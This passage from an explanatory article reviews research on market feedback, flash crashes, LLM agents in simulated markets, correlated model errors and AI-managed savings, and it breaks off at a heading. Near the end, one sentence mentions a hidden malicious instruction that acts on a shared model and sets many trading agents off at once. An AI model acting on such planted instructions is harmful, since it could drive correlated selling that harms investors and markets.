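Here μ is the rate of outside events, such as reactions to news. Each earlier event, at time tᵢ, adds an amount φ to the rate, and φ fades as time passes. Adding up φ over all later times gives n, the average number of further events that one event directly sets off. Those events set off more, so by the same sum as in the stop-loss model, one outside event leads to 1 / (1 − n) events in total, counting itself, as long as n is below 1. Earlier events then set off a fraction n of all events.

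Unlike the feedback gain, n counts price changes in either direction, whatever their size. A market where n is 0.9 may be full of small moves that cancel out, so a high n does not mean a crash is near.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated n for the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 crash. The estimate rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to over 0.7 from 2007 onwards. At those values, one outside event would have led to about 1.4 price changes in 1998 and 3.3 a decade later. Automated trading spread during the same years, so it was a plausible explanation for the rise.

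In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) disputed this rise, finding that n was close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. The results differ mainly because Filimonov and Sornette fitted their model to stretches of well under an hour, whereas Hardiman and colleagues included the effects an event could have on later ones over several days. On this view, automation sped up the feedback without increasing it. If traders now react in seconds rather than hours, a short stretch of data will contain more of their reactions, and n will seem to rise even if the total number of reactions has not changed.

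Long stretches of data create the opposite problem. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014) derived a shortcut for estimating n from how much the number of events varies:

variance / mean = 1 / (1 − n)²

Suppose events never cause one another, but outside news produces an average of 100 events an hour in half of all hours and 300 an hour in the rest. The mean is 200 and the variance is 10,200, so the ratio is 51 and the formula gives an n of 0.86. The true value is 0, but the difference between busy and quiet hours raises the variance, as feedback would.

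*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2015) demonstrated this bias with simulated data that contained no feedback but still produced estimates of n near 1. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) then let the rate of outside events vary over time and rejected the claim that n equals 1 in the markets they studied. Both sides of the dispute still find substantial feedback. The evidence that feedback has grown with automation is much weaker, because the result depends on the time span chosen.

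### Price spikes too fast for people

Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for extremely fast crashes and spikes. To count, a price had to move in the same direction at least ten times in a row, and by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, about 14 per trading day. Nobody could have intervened in most of these. Johnson and colleagues suggest that crowds of competing algorithms produced them by acting on the same signals.

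Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) offer a simpler explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They traced most of the very fast crashes they examined to intermarket sweep orders. US rules generally stop an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one available on another exchange. A trader who sends a sweep order takes over responsibility for this check, so the exchange can fill the order at once. The rule protects only the best price on each exchange, so a large sweep order can use up level after level of one order book while better prices remain further down in another.

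The two explanations have different consequences for testing. If Golub and colleagues are right, one impatient trader and a quirk of the rules are enough to cause a spike, and a test against a recorded order book could reveal it. The crowd explanation needs several algorithms that react together. Trading records show the sweep orders, whereas Johnson and colleagues inferred the crowds from price patterns and a model, so the single-trader explanation has stronger direct evidence. It does not explain why the trader was in such a hurry or why the order book was so thin.

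### Benefits on ordinary days

Automation also makes trading cheaper. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) tested this using a change at the New York Stock Exchange, which began to update its published bids and offers automatically in 2003. The change made algorithms more useful, and the exchange introduced it for different shares at different times. This helped separate the effect of algorithmic trading from the possibility that algorithms may prefer shares that are already easy to trade. When a share received the new system, algorithmic trading increased and spreads narrowed, especially for large companies. Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders, probably because an algorithm can change an outdated price before somebody takes advantage of it.

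The study covers a calm period of mostly rising prices, and Hendershott and colleagues caution that the benefits may not carry over to turbulent markets. *Algorithmic trading and market quality* (Boehmer, Fong and Wu, 2021) covers 42 national share markets from 2001 to 2011. Algorithmic trading improved liquidity on average and made prices reflect information better, but it also increased short-term volatility.

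In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard and colleagues (2018) examined the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price moves in a sample of US shares and checked which way high-frequency traders were trading. When a single share moved, these firms on average traded against the move, which steadied the price. When several shares moved at once, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. The researchers found little evidence that the firms caused extreme moves of either kind.

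A market maker can afford a loss on one share while it earns money on hundreds of others. If many shares fall together, it may reach its loss limits on all of them at once. A program's owner could therefore misjudge how it will behave when the whole market falls, even with an accurate record of how it behaves in single-share crashes.

### What is known about frequency, severity and cause

The growing list of flash crashes is weak evidence that they have become more common. BIS compares sterling's fall with five other abrupt currency moves between 2011 and 2016, but it chose them as notable examples, not as a full count. It also points out that prices sometimes jumped when people traded by telephone. Nobody could have found a crash lasting one second before exchanges recorded trades to the millisecond.

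Even a perfect count of such events would take a long time to show whether automation makes them more likely. Suppose a market had 10 flash crashes in ten years without automated traders and 20 in the next ten years with them. If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Interest rates, trading rules and other conditions would also have changed over the two decades.

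Most of these events have done limited damage. The BIS found no material losses at any systemically important financial institution after sterling's fall, and almost no effect on other markets. Falls that last do far more harm, as in October 1987, when automation was much less advanced. How much people lose seems to depend more on borrowing than on speed, since a trader whose position has been liquidated does not benefit when the price recovers.

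Automated traders took part in all of these events, but they also take part in most ordinary trading, so their presence alone is weak evidence that they caused the events. The evidence is strongest for particular mechanisms, such as hedging rules that require sales after a fall and market makers that withdraw at the same time. The joint staff report on Treasury bonds asks whether better liquidity on most days comes with a greater risk of rare but severe disruptions. Hendershott and colleagues' results and the sterling crash are both compatible with that trade-off, but neither can be used to estimate how many extra crashes, if any, come with cheaper trading.

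## What happens when AI models trade with one another?

In a simulated market, researchers can repeat the same day and replace one trader at a time to see how the outcome changes, which records of real crashes can't show. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) did this with LLM agents in *Machine Spirits*. Most of the models they tested behaved consistently from run to run when they shared a market only with copies of themselves, but when six of these models traded in the same market, the result varied between runs.

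### A price made of forecasts

The experiment repeats one that the economist Cars Hommes and others ran with people and published in 2008. Six participants each advise a pension fund, which can keep its money in a bank at 5% interest per period or buy a share. The share pays an average dividend of 3 per period, so its fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. In each of 50 periods, the advisers forecast the next period's price, and their forecasts set the current one:

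price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Higher forecasts raise the price because a fund buys more of the share when its adviser expects a higher price. The advisers know this, but they don't know the formula or one another's forecasts. They also know the interest rate and the average dividend, which is enough to work out that the share is worth 60. They earn points only for accuracy: 1,300 for a perfect forecast, 637 for one that is off by 5, and nothing for one that is off by 7 or more.

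Any forecast that all six advisers share nearly comes true. If they all forecast 60, the price is exactly 60, and if they all forecast 100, it is 98.1. The price ends up slightly closer to 60 than the average forecast, so it drifts back to 60 unless the advisers keep expecting it to rise.

Suppose the last two prices were 60 and 62. If everyone forecasts 62, the next price is 61.90. But if everyone expects the price to keep rising by 2 each period, they forecast 66, because the forecast is for two periods after the last price they have seen. The next price is then 65.71. If they keep extending the latest rise, the following prices are 72.52 and 84.88. Each rise appears to confirm the trend and makes the next rise larger.

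The program rejects forecasts above 1,000, so the highest possible price is 1,003 / 1.05, or about 955. The agents learn of the forecast limit only if they try to exceed it.

### Each model among its own copies

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets made up of six copies of the same model, and repeated each test 6 to 20 times. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. Four models formed a bubble in every run and ten never did. The remaining model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, formed bubbles in 40% of its runs. People had formed bubbles in five of the six original markets.

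Only GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven models that avoided bubbles made systematic forecasting errors, but did not push the price up far enough for a bubble.

The bubbles came mostly from models of middling ability, which could fit an accelerating curve to past prices but did not keep taking the fundamental value into account. More reasoning does not always make a market steadier. In a test that changed only whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, Qwen3-14B, a smaller Alibaba model, formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of 40 without it. When the researchers left the reasoning off but suggested that the model consider quadratic or exponential trends, it formed bubbles in 52% of 40 runs.

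In theory, a bubble could last even if every trader forecast perfectly. If the gap between the price and 60 grew by exactly 5% each period, the share would earn as much as money in the bank, and everyone's forecasts could be right. In most of the models' bubbles the gap grew faster than that, which is a sign of speculation. OpenAI's o3 formed a bubble in every run, but the gap grew clearly faster than 5% in only one run in six.

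### Six models in one market

For the mixed market, Saxena and colleagues chose six models that had been consistent among their own copies.

| Model | Runs with a bubble among its own copies | Average highest price |
|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 |
| R1-Llama | 0 of 19 | 67 |
| Gemma | 0 of 18 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 |

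In 50 runs of a market with one agent of each kind, bubbles formed in 26. In 15 of these the large price swings came in the first half, in 5 they continued throughout, and in 6 they came only after 25 fairly calm periods. Of the 24 runs without a bubble, 15 had prices that stayed close to 60 and 9 had smaller swings.

Every run used the same models and instructions, so the runs differed only because a language model picks its words partly at random. Reducing this randomness did not make the market predictable. At the lowest setting, 11 of 20 runs still produced a bubble.

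A firm that tested six copies of its model together would go further than the isolated tests described earlier, because the copies respond to one another, but it could still draw the wrong conclusion. Four of the six models never formed a bubble among their own copies, so a firm going by the majority would expect a calm market. With 50 runs, the true chance of a bubble could be anywhere from about 38% to 66%.

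### Why the steady models join in

The price formula shows that the models must have changed their behaviour. Suppose GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had forecast 60 throughout, as they nearly always did among their own copies, while the other four forecast the maximum of 1,000. The average forecast would be 686.7, and the price would be

(686.7 + 3) / 1.05 ≈ 657

Saxena and colleagues give a slightly lower limit of 654.5. Prices in the mixed market rose well above both figures, so at least one of the two steady models must have raised its forecasts.

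The payment rule gives agents a reason to switch to trend following. When the price is 100, an agent that forecasts 60 earns nothing, while a trend follower whose forecast is off by 5 earns 637 points. Switching is sensible for each agent, but each switch removes one of the forecasts that held the price near 60.

Suppose some of the six agents are trend followers, which extend the latest price rise in a straight line, as in the example above, and the rest always forecast 60. With up to three trend followers, the price eventually settles at 60. With four or more, its movements keep growing until they reach the limit on forecasts. A market that starts with two trend followers therefore becomes unstable if just two other agents switch to following the trend.

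Real models can extrapolate more steeply than this. If two agents forecast 1,000 and the other four forecast 60, the price is 358, so a market can meet the researchers' definition of a bubble without the other four starting to extrapolate. Small random differences in early forecasts may determine whether enough agents switch, which would explain why identical markets end so differently. Saxena and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

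### One newcomer among five trend followers

To study the switch more closely, the researchers put a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models first forecast 60 and then began following the trend. Every run produced a bubble, but the added agent affected its shape.

| Market | Periods to reach the peak | Periods for the price to halve afterwards | Newcomer's points per period | Average Qwen3-14B agent's points |
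|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – | – |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 | 388 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 | 406 |

GPT-5 Mini gradually shifted from blending the fundamental value with the trend to relying on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to estimate what the other agents would forecast and based its own forecast on those estimates. It earned more than its rivals, and the price rose and fell faster.

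Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash increased volatility and GPT-5 Mini reduced it. But GPT-5 Mini slowed the price's rise without preventing it, and the price also took longer to come down. Gemini-3-Flash made the bubbles sharper but earned more in this market, so a firm choosing between the two by those earnings would pick it.

### A run on a fund

Agents can also harm one another by leaving a fund too early. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, models a mutual fund with 50 investors. Twenty always stay, and the other 30 are AI agents that each choose whether to redeem their share for 1 now or stay until later. The fund has to sell quickly, so it must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

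Let θ, a number between 0 and 1, be the strength of the fund's investments, and let W be the number of other investors who redeem. An investor who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

| Strength of the fund (θ) | Payoff from staying if no one else redeems | Payoff from staying if all 29 others redeem | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.52 | Redeem |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.92 | Do what the others do |
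| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.05 | Stay |

In the middle case, everyone gains if all stay, but staying is a mistake if everyone else redeems. Staying is still slightly better than redeeming if 26 others redeem, but worse if 27 do. Economists use similar models for bank runs.

The researchers compared Q-learning agents, which trained over 500,000 rounds, with DeepSeek's R1 language model, which made each decision once from a written description. When only one investor could choose, both kinds redeemed from a weak fund and stayed in a strong one, switching near the correct point of 0.5.

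With 30 investors, both kinds still chose correctly when the fund was very weak or very strong. In between, the Q-learning agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher. This is the best rule for an investor who expects every other investor to decide by coin toss.

Some of the 30 language models redeemed and others stayed, even though the researchers gave them all the same prompt and used the least random setting. According to their written reasoning, some stayed because they predicted that the others would stay too, since that was best for everyone. Others predicted a run, treated redeeming and staying as equally likely, or looked for the safest payoff, and all of these redeemed at a θ of 0.55.

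Each line of reasoning was defensible, and nothing in the prompt favoured one over another. Anand and colleagues think tiny numerical differences between separate calls to the model were enough to change which one it followed. As the fund got stronger, more of the agents expected the others to stay.

The models' arithmetic was almost perfect. At a θ of 0.7, for example, they correctly calculated that staying stops being worthwhile once 26.7 others redeem. A test of their understanding of the fund would therefore have found very little wrong, but they had trouble guessing how many others would leave.

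### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues then made the fund's return uncertain. Instead of a sure return based on 2θ, the fund earned 2 with probability θ and otherwise defaulted, leaving those who stayed with nothing. The average return was the same. The language models compared averages and hardly changed their decisions. But the Q-learning agents now withdrew from funds with θ as high as about 0.85, even though staying paid more on average whatever the others did.

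The cause is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burnt by a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Someone who avoids an action after a bad experience never discovers that it is usually good.

Take a fund with a θ of 0.8, and suppose everyone stays. Staying pays 2 in four rounds out of five, or 1.6 on average, while redeeming always pays 1. Suppose an agent has learned the correct value of 1.6. With the learning rate of 0.1 used in the experiment, each default lowers its estimate by a tenth:

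1.60 → 1.44 → 1.30 → 1.17 → 1.05 → 0.94

After five defaults in a row, redeeming looks better to the agent. The chance that any five consecutive rounds are all defaults is one in 3,125, but training includes about 20,000 rounds at each of the 25 values of θ, so such a streak will almost certainly happen. The agent then redeems, receives 1 and learns nothing about staying. It can correct the mistake only when it happens to stay through a random choice. Random choices become rarer during training, falling to fewer than 1% of rounds by the end.

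Agents that redeem also make the trap worse for the others. If all 29 other agents redeem, staying in this fund pays 1.31 when there is no default, so the correct estimate is only 1.05. A single default then brings that estimate below 1.

An unlucky streak could also discourage a lone investor, so testing one investor alone might reveal part of the problem. Anand and colleagues report their single-investor test only for a fund that can't default, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the run depends on interaction among investors.

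Several variations support their explanation. When investors got back 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the same average return, the point at which the agents stopped running fell by about 0.2. Slower learning delayed the run but did not remove its cause. In another version, all investors could redeem and the fund could run out of cash. Redeeming was then risky too, because a mass withdrawal left nothing for investors late in the queue, but it also left nothing for those who stayed. The agents ran from even stronger funds, with a θ of up to about 0.95.

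In experiments on learned collusion, coordination makes the algorithms more money. Anand and colleagues point out that the agents here coordinate on a result that is bad for all of them.

### What private information changes

So far every investor has known the exact value of θ. In another version, each investor received a private estimate that could be slightly too high or too low. Less accurate information made the language models agree more about how to reason.

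The private estimates gave the models a common way to predict one another. An investor with a low estimate can reason that others probably have low ones too, and that those with the lowest will redeem. In theory, this leads all investors to use the same cutoff, about 0.57 for this fund, redeeming if their estimate is below it and staying if it is above. At a θ of 0.55, with estimates off by up to 0.05, all 30 language models expected the others to use a cutoff. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, this time because they had received different estimates.

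When the fund could not default, inaccurate estimates led some Q-learning agents to redeem and others to stay, where before they had all redeemed together. More redeemed than theory predicts. When the fund could default and the estimates were accurate, the agents still redeemed at almost every value of θ.

### Markets where models place orders

The agents in these two experiments forecast prices or decided whether to leave a fund. Other researchers have let language models buy and sell shares, and their earlier results were more reassuring.

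Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran markets with 20 copies of one model over 30 periods. Each agent began with four shares and 100 units of cash, which earned 5% interest per period. The shares paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and the experimenters bought them back for 14 at the end, so their fundamental value was always 14. Human traders in the same market design produced large bubbles. Their average price was typically about 21 units away from 14, compared with less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and about 5 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models.

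Henning and colleagues also put four agents of each model into one market. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the three runs and formed a bubble in the other. Three runs are too few to estimate how often bubbles form, but the result fits the larger experiment by Saxena and colleagues.

Saxena and colleagues summarise two other studies from 2025 that also point to calmer markets. Muntoni found that older models formed fewer bubbles than people, and Wang and colleagues found that newer reasoning models traded on fundamental value. Lopez-Lira (2025) built a more varied market. According to Anand and colleagues, its LLM agents compete with value investors, trend followers, market makers and traders who bet against the crowd.

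Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found much less consistency. They tested 14 models in a market like the one Henning and colleagues used, but with three practice periods followed by 20 trading periods. The agents' prompt included the exact value of each share, which was 14. DeepSeek V3 kept the price almost exactly at that value, but with GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 the price was typically more than 10 units away from it.

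Most of these errors came from following trends. After a recent price rise, the agents forecast further rises, and the effect was usually stronger for forecasts several periods ahead. They also acted on their forecasts more readily than private investors usually do. More bids than offers in one period tended to raise the price in the next, so the agents' forecasts helped create the trend they were following.

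Ouyang and Sui also ran markets with 12 agents from each of two models. Mixing in a steadier model often reduced the errors. For instance, markets that combined DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o Mini had much smaller errors than markets of GPT-4o Mini alone. But some pairs did about as badly as the worse model alone, as if the trend followers had led the steadier agents to follow the trend too.

### Prompts, memory and new versions

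Two models took part in both of these share-trading experiments, with very different results.

| Model | Typical distance of the price from 14 in Henning and colleagues' markets | In Ouyang and Sui's markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |

The markets had nearly the same rules, so the gap probably comes from the wording of the prompts, the number of periods, chance or small changes to the models. Whatever the reason, a result for one model in one set-up is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another.

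Ouyang and Sui tested the effect of wording by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged 20 habits of thought. Prices apparently averaged about 17 without these instructions. Encouraging the idea that old valuation rules no longer applied raised the average to 22.5, and warning against it lowered the average to 14.9. Many other warnings made no clear difference. In the fund experiment, replacing the story about a mutual fund with an abstract choice between A and B made the language models redeem less often, even though the payoffs were the same.

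Some models may also recognise the experiments. When Saxena and colleagues showed the instructions to o3, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, all four could name the 2008 study. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes used the price formula, which its prompt did not contain. Its profits among the Qwen3-14B agents may therefore reflect memory as well as skill.

Memorisation can't explain all of the results. None of the models correctly guessed how high the bubbles had gone, and Qwen3-14B, whose bubbles most resembled those of people, showed no sign of familiarity with the study. In the fund experiment, a model that was only recalling the textbook answer should have given it every time, but R1's answers were split.

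The markets were also small and simple, so the results may not carry over to real ones. Each agent in the *Machine Spirits* market supplied a sixth of the average forecast, which gave it far more influence than a single trader usually has in a real market. The agents earned points for accuracy and owned no shares. An agent that forecast a price of 900 just before the crash scored nothing for that period, while a trader who had bought at 900 could have been ruined. The mixed market with varying results was only one combination of six models, and the markets with five Qwen3-14B agents formed a bubble every time.

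Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, and an update can change behaviour a lot. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, copies of Llama 3.1 typically left the price 10.7 units away from its fundamental value, while copies of Llama 3.3 left it only 0.2 away. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini were just as accurate when trading only with copies of themselves, but both still followed the trend when outnumbered.

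## Are similar agents more dangerous than different ones?

When six different language models traded in one simulated market, bubbles formed in about half the runs, although most of the models had been calm among their own copies. The Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund and other authorities have warned about the opposite danger, as Kohli (2026) notes in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. They fear a monoculture, a population of agents that share a model, data or rule and so tend to act alike. The argument has four steps:

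1. Many agents use the same few models, data or rules.
2. Their errors and reactions are therefore correlated.
3. They therefore buy or sell the same things at the same time.
4. The market cannot absorb so many orders on one side, so prices move sharply.

Agents that share a model may still make different decisions, and agents that make the same decision don't necessarily destabilise the market. For example, a thousand agents that all buy after a price fall would steady it.

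### Why correlation does not average out

Independent traders do little harm in large numbers because most of their purchases and sales cancel out. Suppose each of N agents is as likely to buy as to sell, and its order has a standard deviation of σ shares. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' orders, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always do the same. The variance of the average order is

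σ² / N + (1 − 1/N) × ρσ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks to nothing but the second approaches ρσ². Adding agents therefore can't bring the variance of the average below ρσ². The square root of the variance, multiplied by N, gives the typical size of the net order that reaches the market. With σ at 100 shares, it grows like this:

| Agents | Typical net order if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 0.1 |
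|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 shares | 1,400 | 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 316,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | 32 million |

With a million agents, a correlation of 0.01 makes the net order 100 times as large as it would be with no correlation. A firm that tests one agent will see the same order size in all three columns.

Another way to express this is the effective number of independent agents, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). If ρ is positive, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large N is. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model bet on the answers to 50 questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, so the ten were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they got 67.6% of the answers right, no better than the 70.2% that one agent achieved alone.

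### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A few companies supply most language models. According to figures Kohli cites, one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and three providers received 88% of companies' spending on access to models. These figures cover all uses, not just trading. Large banks and funds mostly don't let language models trade, so the claim that traders share models applies best to private investors' agents.

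Choosing another provider may not make an agent very different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer raised agreement by only two to seven percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often, even when their developers and designs differed.

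However, models can agree more often than random guessing predicts and still be independent. If one wrong answer is tempting, so that 60% of wrong models choose it while 30% and 10% choose the other two, two independent models that are both wrong will agree 46% of the time. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and on which models and questions they include.

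The same problem affects forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. But if two forecasters give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 80 percentage points, even if they worked independently. Part of the correlation therefore comes from surprising events rather than from similar models.

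*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies a setting closer to trading. The researchers removed the part of each model's actions that responded to the gap between price and fundamental value, then compared what remained. More capable pairs of models acted more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The result comes from seven models, which form 21 pairs, so it needs repeating with more models.

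Agents that use the same model can still make different decisions. In the mutual fund experiment by Anand and colleagues, identical language models with identical prompts split between redeeming and staying invested. Correlation between language models is well established, but its size in real trading is not.

### Currency algorithms that traded alike

Older trading algorithms also acted alike, and researchers could measure this in a real market. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2009) studied two years of euro, dollar and yen trading on a platform that recorded whether a computer or a person sent each order.

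Chaboud and colleagues' test uses the fact that two traders who both want to buy dollars can't trade with each other. If computers and people each posted half of the waiting offers and traders met at random, computers would accept as many offers from other computers as from people. Computers with similar strategies would trade with one another less often than that. Chaboud and colleagues found this pattern for all three currency pairs, and for the euro and dollar they found it every day.

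On 16 August 2007 the yen rose sharply against the dollar twice. Both times, computers as a group sold dollars for yen, mostly to people, while the buy and sell orders that people initiated nearly balanced. Human traders later bought dollars and partly reversed the move. Market participants blamed investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to invest elsewhere and were now rushing to repay. Such a rush can happen without algorithms, since the yen rose about 7% in one day in October 1998, before this trading platform allowed algorithmic trading.

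Over the full two years, more algorithmic trading did not make exchange rates more volatile, and may have made them slightly less so. To separate cause from effect, Chaboud and colleagues used the share of trading floors equipped for algorithmic trading. Installing the equipment takes months, so one volatile day can't change that share. In the published version, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) concluded that the correlation among algorithms' trades did not harm market quality, "at least not on average".

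A likely reason is that many of the algorithms were correcting prices. If the euro is too cheap in yen, given its price in dollars and the dollar's price in yen, many computers will buy it at once and the discrepancy will disappear. Similar agents are dangerous when their shared strategy pushes prices further in the direction they are already moving.

### Similar portfolios in August 2007

Firms can trade alike without sharing any software. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used mathematical models to choose shares suffered record losses. Most were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the whole market falls, a market-neutral fund gains on the shares it sold short roughly what it loses on the shares it owns.

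The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of this kind in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007). Each day the strategy bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better.

| Day | Return of the simulated strategy |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% |
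| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% |

In 2006 the standard deviation of the strategy's daily return had been about 0.5%. Real funds had borrowed to increase their returns, which also magnified their losses. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. Many funds had reduced their positions by Friday and so missed part of the rebound.

Khandani and Lo think one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to meet margin calls on investments in credit markets. Suppose two funds both own share A and have shorted share B. When the first fund closes its positions, it sells A and buys back B. A's price falls and B's rises, so the second fund loses on both. If its loss limit then forces it to close its own positions, it makes the same trades. An index that contains both shares would barely move. The US share market moved little on the Tuesday and Wednesday,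 although it fell by nearly 3% on Thursday.

The number of funds holding similar positions had grown gradually, and few people realised how large it was. Competition reduced the simulated strategy's average daily return from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, before trading costs, and funds borrowed more to keep their profits up. Testing the strategy on the crisis of August 1998 would not have revealed the danger, because it showed no sign of stress then, although other kinds of hedge fund were in trouble.

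In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to show that the selling probably began in July. They also found signs that market makers withdrew from 8 August onward, which left fewer buyers for the funds' shares. They had at first believed that some insiders knew what had happened, but now thought that even those directly involved may not have seen what was happening more widely.

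All this evidence is indirect, as Khandani and Lo stress, because they had no access to the funds' accounts. But the quick rebound fits forced selling better than a strategy that had stopped working. If they are right, the monoculture argument doesn't require firms to share a model, because separate firms can reach similar positions by looking for the same profits with similar methods.

### A model of AI-managed household wealth

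Kohli simulates what might happen if AI agents managed part of households' savings. The agents trade 20 shares whose underlying returns come from real US companies between 1990 and 2022. They follow rules that Kohli designed to match research on how language models behave, but are not language models themselves.

Each agent has a view of which shares will do well. In the main version, 40% of the variation in these views comes from the client's circumstances and 60% from the model. Of the model's part, 48% is common to all providers. Let H be the chance that two random clients have the same provider. The correlation between two clients' views is then

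ρ = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × H)

| How clients are spread over providers | H | Correlation | Effective number of independent investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in worldwide chatbot use | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| As in companies' spending on models | 0.28 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| Equally over ten providers | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| A separate provider for every client | 0 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

Millions of clients therefore act like about two independent investors, and this number cannot exceed 3.5 however many providers there are. The lower limit on the correlation depends heavily on the 48% figure, which Kohli took from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

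The agents also have automatic risk rules, which the program checks every day. Half of them sell shares when recent volatility rises above a target. Thirty per cent halve their holdings once a client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. The agents trade immediately, and clients consult them more often after large market moves.

Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' selling lowered the whole market by more than 0.6% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These figures were about 1.5 to 1.9 times those for a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days. The margin of error on this comparison is wide.

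Market-wide selling did not increase when more clients used the same provider. Replacing the current mix with ten equal providers changed it by 0.2%, far less than the margin of error. Kohli also simulated 240 markets with randomly chosen settings, and provider concentration did not help forecast later market-wide selling. An index combining the agents' total orders, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation.

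An agent that prefers one share usually sells another to buy it, so similar views mostly move money between shares. The whole market falls only if agents sell shares in general, which the risk rules make them do. This matches the early days of the August 2007 losses, when crowded positions lost money while the overall market was calm.

Kohli concludes that similar views cause crowding in individual shares. When the agents acted more strongly on their views, the extreme five-day price moves they caused in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.9%, while market-wide selling hardly changed. Using ten equal providers reduced the crowding by at most about 5%, while tailoring advice more closely to each client reduced it by 10% to 15%. The simulation therefore links crowding more clearly to the agents' views than to the number of providers.

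The number of providers did matter when one of them went wrong. Kohli gave one provider's agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. Prices fell by up to 1.05% when that provider had 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. If every provider received the same false information, diversity gave no protection.

This helps to reconcile Kohli's result with *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which recommends using different models to prevent correlated trading. That analysis concerns agents that all react to one trigger, such as a hidden malicious instruction that works on their shared model. Using different models may not help if the trigger works on all of them. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), mixing three models did not stop hundreds of LLM agents from crashing a simulated market after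 a headline.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points, but made the slower 2008 fall slightly shallower. In 2008, they sold early and had begun to buy again before the market reached its lowest point.

No large-scale data exist yet on how such agents trade, so the percentages are not forecasts for a real market. The simulation has no arbitrageurs or value traders who could buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them. Its finding about concentration depends partly on its design, because the simulated language models mainly determine which shares to favour, while separate rules determine when to reduce risk. A real LLM agent might do both, in which case one provider's update could change when millions of clients sell.

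### When difference destabilises

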